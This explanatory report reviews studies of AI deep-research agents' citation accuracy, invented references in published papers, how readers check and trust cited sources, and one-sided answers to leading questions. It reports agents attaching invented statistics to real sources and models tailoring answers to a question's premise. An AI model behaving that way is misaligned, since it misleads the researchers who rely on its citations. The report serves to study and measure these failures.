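A failed citation typically links to a real page on the right subject. A researcher who opens it sees, for example, a study of school start times, and has to read further to find that the study doesn't contain the figure in the answer. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Three open models did worse overall, and produced a report with usable citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

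Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on tool calls for two of the models, from 2 to 150 per question. A tool call is one search or one page opened. The cited sources supported the models' claims less often as the limit rose.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
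| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but this is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, which was 79% of its starting score, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload: a model that has read more pages mixes up which page contained which fact. This is plausible and fits Claude's steady decline. It fits GPT-5.4's results less well, since most of that model's decline came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with little change from 10 to 100. The paper doesn't report how many questions or citations went into each row, so some of these drops may be noise. An agent limited to two calls may also write a short answer with a few simple facts, which are easier to support than the comparisons in a long report.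 The test doesn't show that limiting an agent to two calls gives better research, because it doesn't measure what the shorter answers left out.

### How far to trust the 39% to 77%

The scoring pushes these figures down because the judge gives a claim zero if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. Counting uncertainty as failure makes sense for a reader who wants proof, but it means a failed claim isn't necessarily false or even unsupported.

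The rule that applies a citation to any uncited sentences before it also lowers the scores. A human reader might assume that a link at the end of a paragraph covers only the last sentence, and find no fault with the citation. Longer reports may well have more such paragraphs, which could explain part of the fall in scores in the test of search depth.

The judge may not have received the whole page, either. It received only 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words, for the check on topic. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether the check on support used the same shortened text. If it did, any fact in the second half of a long article would have counted as missing.

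The judge was itself a language model, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing between 50 and 100 of its decisions. Some of the same researchers later tested eight models as judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), comparing their verdicts on 624 pairs of claims and citations with labels that a person had reviewed. The best judge of support, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A judge with 0.75 on both would be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it found support, and would miss a quarter of the citations that did support their claim.

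That test was harder than ordinary use because Leung and colleagues had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Still, the pass rate on support was oddly low, at only 18% of the pairs. Even if every pass came from an unedited claim, roughly half of the unedited claims must have failed too, so either the original text had poor citations or the standard was very strict. Some judges tended to accept bad citations and others to reject good ones, so a study could report a noticeably different support rate for the same answers if it used a different judge.

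### Why the tests disagree

Other tests have produced quite different figures. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems in DeepResearch Bench's original 2025 evaluation. The best system on DRACO, a February 2026 benchmark, scored 65% on citation quality.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured AI-Q, an open-source deep research agent from Nvidia, in two ways on the same 50 questions. Its citation precision was 88%, meaning most of the links it gave were good, but its citation recall was 65%, meaning over a third of the sentences that needed support didn't have enough. Either number could be reported as the system's citation accuracy.

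A citation score also depends on how the test treats missing pages. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench assumes that cited pages can be retrieved. If 10 of an answer's 100 citations have invented links and 81 of the other 90 hold up, a test that leaves out the invented ones will give the answer 90% instead of 81%. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each sentence against the text that the agent downloaded, so their results don't change if a page later moves behind a paywall.

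Some tests score individual statements, and others score whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports both measures from a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of medical answers. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A low failure rate per statement can produce a high one per answer. If each statement independently has a 10% chance of lacking support, an answer with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

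Citation precision, with dead links counted as failures, is the right measure for a reader who wants to know how many of a report's links fail to support its claims. Someone who plans to reuse sentences from the report needs citation recall, which is usually lower.

### Which part of the system makes the error

Deep research agents split their work among several language models, and errors can enter at any stage. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three have a searcher that condenses web pages, a researcher that writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a separate reporter that drafts the chapters.

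The method starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. A judge model compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator introduced the problem, the search ends there. Otherwise the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the information and repeats the comparison, until it finds an error or reaches the original web page. When people classified 50 sentences, their labels matched the method's for 76% of them.

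On 20 questions, citation recall in the final reports was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. The method traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, 15% to the researcher and almost none to the searcher. In MS-Agent, it traced about half to the orchestrator and about half to the reporter.

The researcher agent was also unreliable. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled AI-Q's internal notes, they found mistakes in 71% of the researcher's sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. The orchestrator still gets most of the blame, partly because many notes never reach the report. The search for an error's source also begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so if the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The 85% therefore probably overstates the orchestrator's share.

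The agent AI-Q made mistakes in 4% of its extracts from single pages, but in 62% of its summaries of several search results. This supports the idea that models fail to match claims to the right sources when they combine several sources.

The kind of error also matters to a reader. About 70% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation mistakes, in which the system had found some basis for the sentence but left out a citation or gave too few. A reader may be able to find the missing source. The other 30% or so were hallucinations, sentences unsupported by anything the agent had received. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise but invented statistics to real sources. For example, in an answer about school start times, it might write "grades rose by 4.7%" and link to a real study that doesn't report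 that number.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. The first added one instruction not to use information without a citation. The second gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but with 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, that gain could be partly chance. The second also raised precision from 88% to 94%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it helps.

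### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references get published even though authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to remove them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues use the increase over the earlier level as their estimate of the share of references that were invented. By August 2025, this estimate had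 reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

That comes to about 12,700 invented references in August 2025. Assuming the trend continued to December, the researchers estimate 146,932 for the year. Nearly two thirds of the August count came from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample and scaled up the result.

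Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem isn't confined to a small number of fake papers. Invented references are more common among authors with few earlier publications and in small teams. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

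The second large audit, a letter by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found a far smaller number. It covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and February 2026. *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a summary from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's university, reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

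Both audits found a steep rise in invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers in the Topaz audit with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

### Why the two counts differ

The choice of papers explains only part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues found that about 0.004% of the references they checked were invented, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for the same archive in August 2025. Timing explains a little of this difference, because the Topaz audit starts in 2023, when invented references were rare.

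The choice of references probably explains more. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each article it lists, and left out the other 23%. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong number or one that belonged to another paper. GPT-4o tends to give real DOIs for invented papers, which shows how that can happen. But the audit did not count invented references with no identifier, which may be more common.

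The two teams also set different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues tried to confirm that each reference was invented, ruling out formatting errors such as shortened titles. Practical Neurology notes that they tested how often the references they flagged were in fact invented, but not how many invented references they missed. Their total is therefore close to a minimum. Zhao and colleagues don't identify individual references as invented. Their estimate assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their 2022 level, so anything else that made titles harder to match after that would inflate it. Real papers whose titles a language model garbled would also add to the estimate.

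But the larger audit can also miss invented references, because Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. Google Scholar builds some entries from the reference lists of other papers, so invented references now appear there as entries. Once a few authors have copied an invented reference, it can pass the test. A researcher who looks up a suspicious title should therefore find the article itself, or its page on the journal's site, rather than rely on an entry that shows only that others have cited it.

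Neither audit shows which tool produced the errors. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which makes these models a likely cause. They also suggest that the rise from mid-2024 reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, but the reference lists can't show whether an author used a deep research agent or a chatbot answering from memory. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, and list paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Neither rate measures how often any product fails, because authors delete some bad references and write many good ones themselves.

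### Screening by conferences, and official reports

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking tools, reports that after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, the detection company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. Some publishers now check references automatically. The conference ICLR ran a checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed invented citations. The organisers also reported a significant number of false alarms, so a person still has to look at each flagged reference before accusing an author.

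Consultancies and governments have had the same problem. Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (TechRadar, June 2026) that a report about AI from the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues point to fake citations in a US government report on children's health, which Trump administration officials played down. The researchers expect such errors to be more common in official and corporate reports than in science, where databases of published papers make references easy to check, but they did not measure how common the errors are.

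## Whether readers check the sources, and what checking costs

People who read an AI answer rarely open its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center monitor their devices in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one.

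The true rate may be slightly higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the next page a person opened and only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, and some may have cited different pages by then. Many everyday searches matter too little to be worth checking, so the figure is weak evidence of how often someone writing a briefing for a school board would check sources.

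People click more often in experiments that ask them to judge an answer, though still in a minority of cases. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students hovered over and clicked ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, about 22% and 12% respectively. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the products, but larger experiments also found low rates.

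In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed each of 308 US adults four answers with clickable sources. Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers on average, but 189 people never opened any, and 45 opened at least one for every answer.

### What links do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Each participant rated nine answers from Google's AI summaries, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. One group saw the text with links and another saw it without. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. They were larger among people without a college degree, so links may sway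 academic researchers less.

Li and Aral also gave each person in the group with links some answers in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because each altered answer had just one bad link and the rest of its links still worked. Most of the bad links were broken, which nobody could discover without clicking. Participants given links spent an average of six seconds longer on each answer, so few can have read a source. The experiment shows that people don't notice one bad link among several, but it didn't test how they would react to an answer whose sources were all fake.

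Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to testing that. They invited 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a website running GPT-4. The site showed each person's answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

Trust averaged 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and therefore about 0.13 points higher than with none.

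The paper reports that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no statistical test of the 0.13-point difference, and the two figures behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. There is clearer evidence that participants partly noticed irrelevant citations, since they trusted them less than relevant ones.

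Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. Participants checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and they trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check. The researchers think doubt prompted the checks, but the checks might have caused the doubt, and the correlation doesn't show which came first. Participants who found a random citation trusted later answers no less than before.

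### Why sources can also reduce reliance on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured what people did with an answer rather than how much they said they trusted it. Participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

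| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. The last row is closest to a real cited answer, which nearly always includes an explanation. Compared with the second row, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 6 percentage points, but more than three quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answers.

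These results fit the experiments on trust. Every reader sees the links, which make an answer look a little more credible, but only those who open one can learn that the page contradicts the answer. Kim and colleagues saw both effects. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, while agreement with the answer fell by 10 points.

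The sources also differed in quality. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. The random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues could not help anyone correct a mistake. Sources therefore help readers catch errors when the pages are good and the readers read them.

Sources don't help everyone who clicks them. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of person who does.

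Contradictions within an answer were also a useful clue, and checking for them takes seconds and requires no links. Three of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

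### Speed and accuracy against ordinary search

Sources take time to read, and people often use AI to save time. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, measured this trade-off in spring 2023. They asked 90 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, and gave them either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that gave no sources.

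People using the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On four easy comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. On the fifth, which involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

Most people who went wrong had asked a single question and accepted the reply. All 11 people who split the comparison into four or more queries got correct information and chose the right car. No one who received a wrong figure asked about it again, and both groups rated their tools equally reliable.

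In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the researchers coloured numbers in the answer by the probability the model had assigned them when generating it. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. On the hard comparison, accuracy rose from 26% without colours to 53% with red alone, and to 58% when the tool also marked the more probable numbers in green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again.

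This test favours highlighting, because the researchers arranged for the model's confidence to be low exactly where it was likely to be wrong. They supplied the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard comparison. If a model had high confidence in a wrong answer, the error would be highlighted in green. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and by less when it included green as well as orange, but lower trust is useful only if it falls on the claims that are wrong.

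### How researchers check in practice

Academics have more training in judging sources than most participants in these experiments. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics, mostly PhD students, use AI tools for research tasks they had already planned. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, then gave an interview. The researchers told them only afterwards that the study was about verification.

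Participants most often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. One suspected that a summary didn't use the paper's own language. Another noticed that the model had merged two items from a list in the paper. Participants also grew suspicious when bold statements had no references, or when they had come across invented references before.

Checking claims that clash with what you already know works less well on unfamiliar topics, because you notice fewer clashes. One participant accepted an unfamiliar evaluation method as useful without looking further. Others took more care with unfamiliar topics, so inexperience didn't always lead to less checking. But researchers will rarely check a false claim that fits what they already believe, even if the claim is important.

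Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another piece of work. This saves effort on material they never use. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the checking may never happen, and cite earlier research showing that information people first accept as true continues to influence their reasoning. By the time a researcher writes the paper, an unchecked claim may feel like background knowledge.

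Finding one quotation in its source could also lead a participant to stop checking. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotations, looked up the second of several quotations in an answer. The words were in the paper, but the model had joined parts of two separate sentences, so it was a misquotation. The participant accepted it and didn't check the first quotation or the next two. Even an exact match would have been weak evidence that the others were accurate. If a fifth of an answer's quotations are wrong, checking one at random will find no error 80% of the time.

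Several checking strategies failed:

- One participant asked the model three times for better sources, and received invented references and the same two links again.
- Some searched a paper for the model's wording and found nothing, because the model had paraphrased it.
- One relied on a label from Consensus that wrongly described a paper as a systematic review, and discarded the paper because of it.
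- Several took a source to be relevant from its title, then opened it and found that it didn't address their question.

Some participants asked a second AI tool the same question and were reassured when the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two tools can draw on the same web pages and similar training data. Participants had more success when they looked up the cited paper in Google Scholar and read the relevant part.

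The study probably overstates how careful researchers are, because people thinking aloud mention when they decide to check a claim but rarely mention the claims they accept without thinking.

### What a spot check can find

A common compromise is to check a few citations and trust the rest if they hold up. Suppose a report has 40 citations and 8 of them don't support their claims. That is slightly better than the best model did in the strict audit by Onweller and colleagues. The chance that the first random check finds a sound citation is 32/40. If it does, 31 of the remaining 39 are sound, and so on. For five checks:

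32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36 = 0.31

A reader who checks five citations at random will therefore find none of the 8 bad ones about 31% of the time. With ten checks, that falls to about 8%. The table gives the chance of finding nothing wrong for other numbers of bad citations.

| Bad citations out of 40 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 30% | 5% |
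| 8 | 31% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 6% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

Five clean checks are good evidence that the report isn't terrible, but much weaker evidence that it is good. A report with half of its citations bad would pass all five checks only about 2% of the time, but one with a third of them bad would pass about 12% of the time.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad citation they check. If a reader recognises only three quarters, the chance of finding no bad citations in five checks rises from 31% to 43%. Readers could realistically miss some, because a typical bad citation leads to a real page on the right subject.

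A spot check also corrects few errors. Five random checks find one of the 8 bad citations on average, which leaves 7 in the report. Finding all 8 means checking nearly all 40 citations, because even after 39 checks there is a 20% chance that the last one is bad. Random checks help a reader decide whether to trust a report's citations in general, but they are a poor way to protect one important claim, because five checks out of 40 will miss it seven times out of eight.

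### When a cited answer saves time

A cited answer saves time if:

model's time + (claims checked × minutes per check) + cost of extra errors < time to search oneself

The extra-errors term is the time lost to mistakes that remain in the answer, beyond those the researcher's own search would have left. In the car experiment nobody could check a source, so the middle term was close to zero and the outcome depended on whether the errors outweighed the time saved. The AI tool saved 1.8 minutes per decision. If one decision in ten is of the hard kind, and the two tools are equally accurate on the others, then over 100 decisions the AI tool saves 180 minutes and adds between four and five wrong choices. It is worth using only if a wrong choice loses the user less than about 39 minutes, which is unlikely for someone really buying a car.

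When an answer cites sources, the time needed to check each one matters most. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants spent about one minute longer on a question when they clicked a source. The questions were simple and factual, and the sources were short web pages. Checking a claim against an academic paper takes longer, because the reader has to find the right passage or table and work out what the study measured.

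Suppose the researcher asking about school start times gets a report with 40 claims and one citation for each, and 8 of the citations are bad. The model takes 10 minutes to produce the report, checking each citation takes 4 minutes, and searching without AI would take two hours. The conclusion depends on 6 of the 40 claims.

| Approach | Model | Checking | Total | Bad citations left, on average |
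|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 10 min | 0 min | 10 min | 8 |
| Check the 6 claims that matter | 10 min | 24 min | 34 min | 6.8, none behind the conclusion |
| Check all 40 | 10 min | 160 min | 170 min | 0 |
| Search without AI | – | – | 120 min | Depends on the researcher |

Using AI search and checking every claim takes 50 minutes longer than searching by hand, and would save time only if each check took less than 2.75 minutes. Checking only the 6 claims that matter saves 86 minutes. It would still break even at 18 minutes per check, which is enough time to confirm that a study contains the figure and to read how the study was done.

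Checking nothing is fastest but very risky. If the bad citations are spread at random, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the 6 important claims has a bad citation. The researcher has no evidence yet for such a claim, though it may still be true.

The example leaves out the time needed to fix what the checks find. If the researcher spends 15 minutes finding a better source for each bad citation, the 6 checks lead to about 18 minutes of repairs on average, which brings the total to 52 minutes and still saves 68. That saving disappears if the 6.8 bad citations that remain each lead to more than 10 minutes of lost time. They may do no harm in private notes, but in a published paper each could mislead a reader or require a correction, so a researcher who copies whole paragraphs from the report needs to check every claim in them.

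These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At one minute per check, checking all 40 claims would bring the total to 50 minutes, far less than a two-hour search. For a question that a researcher could answer from two familiar papers in 15 minutes, even six checks would take too long. The comparison also ignores what people learn while searching. Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that researchers most often noticed errors because of prior knowledge, and someone who has read ten studies on school timetables will notice more errors next time.

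### Choosing which claims to check

The saving depends on picking the right claims to check. One way to pick them is to write the conclusion in one sentence and ask, for each claim, whether the conclusion would change if the claim were false. For example, an answer might recommend that a school district move its start time from 7:30 to 8:30 because grades will rise at a cost the district can afford.

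| Claim in the answer | Would the recommendation change if it were false? |
|---|---|
| Many high schools start before 8 a.m. | No |
| Teenagers fall asleep later than young children | No, if studies have measured grades directly |
| Grades rose in three districts that started an hour later | Yes |
| Grades did not rise over the same period in similar districts that kept the old time | Yes, because otherwise something else may have raised them |
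| The change added 2% to the cost of school buses | Yes |
| Most parents favour a later start | Only if the board needs their support |

Three of the six claims clearly need checking, and a fourth might. A reader who already favours later start times probably wouldn't find any of the three odd, so checking only what seems surprising, as many of the 16 researchers did, could miss all of them.

If an important claim has no citation, the researcher has to drop it or search for evidence, which takes longer than opening a link. If several claims cite the same study, the researcher can check them all by reading it once.

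How much one wrong claim matters depends on how the claims fit together. The recommendation above depends on both the effect on grades and the cost of buses, so an error in either undermines it. If three independent studies each showed higher grades, the recommendation could still stand without one of them. When time is short, it makes sense to start by checking the claims that have no other support.

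Among claims of similar importance, exact numbers, quotations and statements about cause are worth checking first. Numbers and quotations are quick to compare with the source, and statements about cause often go beyond what the study supports. The check should also cover any words that limit the finding, such as "in first-period classes".

Checking a few of the remaining claims at random can then show whether the rest of the answer is good enough to use as background. Deciding how many to check in advance helps keep the researcher from stopping after one clean result. If a random check fails, the researcher can check more claims or keep only those already confirmed. It is best to check the important claims before building on them, because a failure found then sets the researcher back a few minutes, while one found after the briefing is written may mean starting again.

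## Accurate citations in a one-sided answer

Suppose ten equally good studies have measured grades at schools that moved to a later start. In four, average grades rose by 5 points out of 100, and in the other six they did not change. A researcher asks a chatbot, "Why do later school start times improve teenagers' grades?" The chatbot describes the four positive studies accurately, links to each one and concludes that later start times raise grades by about 5 points.

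All four cited studies exist, the researcher can open them, they support the claims, and the model drew on them. But the average effect across all ten studies is only 2 points, and most of the ten found no effect.

A reader can't discover the missing studies just by opening the links, because the four cited pages would look the same if the other six studies didn't exist. Papers often mention earlier work that disagrees with them, so a careful reader might learn of some that way. But a study from 2018 can't mention one from 2022, and someone checking a single figure will probably go straight to the results. Studies also differ in size and quality, so four large trials could outweigh six small ones, but the reader can't judge that without knowing that the six exist.

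Leaving out half of a source is easier to catch than leaving out a whole study. If a cited page lists arguments on both sides and the answer repeats only one side, anyone who reads the page will notice.

### Answers that follow the question

The researcher's question assumed that later start times improve grades. The model may build its searches from those words and then write the explanation the question asks for. For this reason, Ben Stolovitz, quoted by Willison (2025), worries about models that support any premise with citations. He argues that so much has been written that someone acting in good faith can find evidence for almost any conclusion, and that ChatGPT, unlike a human librarian or scholar, has no consistent view of the world.

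Users have noticed the same thing. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise, mostly PhD students and industry professionals, use Google and one of three AI search products: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. For part of each session, the researchers asked participants for their opinions on public debates, then gave them questions that leaned one way, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" Nineteen participants complained that answers took the side implied by the question, and 19 that answers picked out only part of what their sources said. These figures count people who complained, so they don't show what share of answers had these faults.

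The study also found that participants clicked an average of 0.5 sources when the question matched their own view and 1.7 when it went against their view. They therefore checked less when a one-sided answer was more likely to agree with them.

Some of the same researchers then built an automated audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They put 168 debate questions to AI search products and deep research agents. A typical question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labelled each statement in the answer as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

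| System | One-sided answers | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% |

A long answer with accurate citations can still be one-sided. GPT-5's deep research agent had the most accurate citations and wrote about 142 statements per answer, but more than half of its answers to debate questions left out one side entirely.

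The percentages are harder to interpret. A user who asks "Why can alternative energy not..." is asking for reasons on one side, so a one-sided reply is partly what they requested. Some debates also have much better evidence on one side, and the audit didn't compare answers with the evidence. On the other hand, the test is easy to pass. The answer about school start times would count as balanced with one added sentence saying that some researchers disagree, even without any mention of the six studies. The audit dates from August 2025, and the products have since changed.

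The wording of a question could bias an answer when the model searches or when it writes. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) isolated the writing stage by giving eight models a fixed set of clinical trial abstracts. The researchers asked pairs of opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and used another model to judge which way each answer said the evidence pointed. The conclusions agreed for 72.0% of opposite pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice.

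With the sources fixed, opposite wording added only about 4 percentage points of disagreement, and most of the disagreement came from chance variation between runs. The overlap in citations hardly changed, so a reader comparing the two reference lists would have seen almost no sign that the conclusion had shifted. The effect grew in longer conversations where the user kept pressing one view. The small effect in single questions suggests that wording may distort answers more during the search, although medical questions and public debates are too different for a firm comparison.

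Wording matters in other tests too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions best when the wording agreed with the truth, less well when it was neutral and worst when it contradicted the truth. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about each case in 54 phrasings, and found that a model could have high average accuracy and still get almost no case right in every phrasing. That standard is harsh, because a model that was right 95% of the time on each phrasing would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases if its errors were independent.

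A false detail in the question can do much more harm. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly. When the researchers changed one fact in each question, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the rates don't apply to ordinary research. But a researcher who misremembers what a trial measured, and asks why it found higher grades, also puts a false detail in the question.

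Models do reject some false premises. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six corrected the question. Fact-checkers had already investigated that claim. When a model finds four sound studies showing higher grades, there is no similar fact-check to signal that the answer is one-sided.

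### What the search can reach

A neutral question can also produce a one-sided answer if the search reaches only some of the studies. Suppose the four positive studies are recent, free to read and widely reported, while the six others are older papers behind paywalls or reports that exist only in print. A model with no tendency to agree with the user would still cite only the four positive ones.

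Every question in the news test came from a BBC article, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 did so in 0.2% of its responses, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. The BBC tells AI companies not to crawl its site and has threatened legal action against those that do. Stanford HAI attributes the gap to such restrictions at least as much as to the quality of each product's search.

When a model can't reach the best source, it may use another one without indicating the substitution. One test question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A reader who opened that site would have found support for the answer. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source in the test, even though five of the six BBC services publish in other languages.

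The choice of papers can change the conclusion of a literature review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two reviews of research on changes in food systems, using the same prompt but different sets of papers. The model selected one set and the researchers selected the other, both from the same 280 papers, and the two sets overlapped by only 20%. The model's selection led to a mainstream, technocratic review. The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community and led to a review that was critical and attentive to power.

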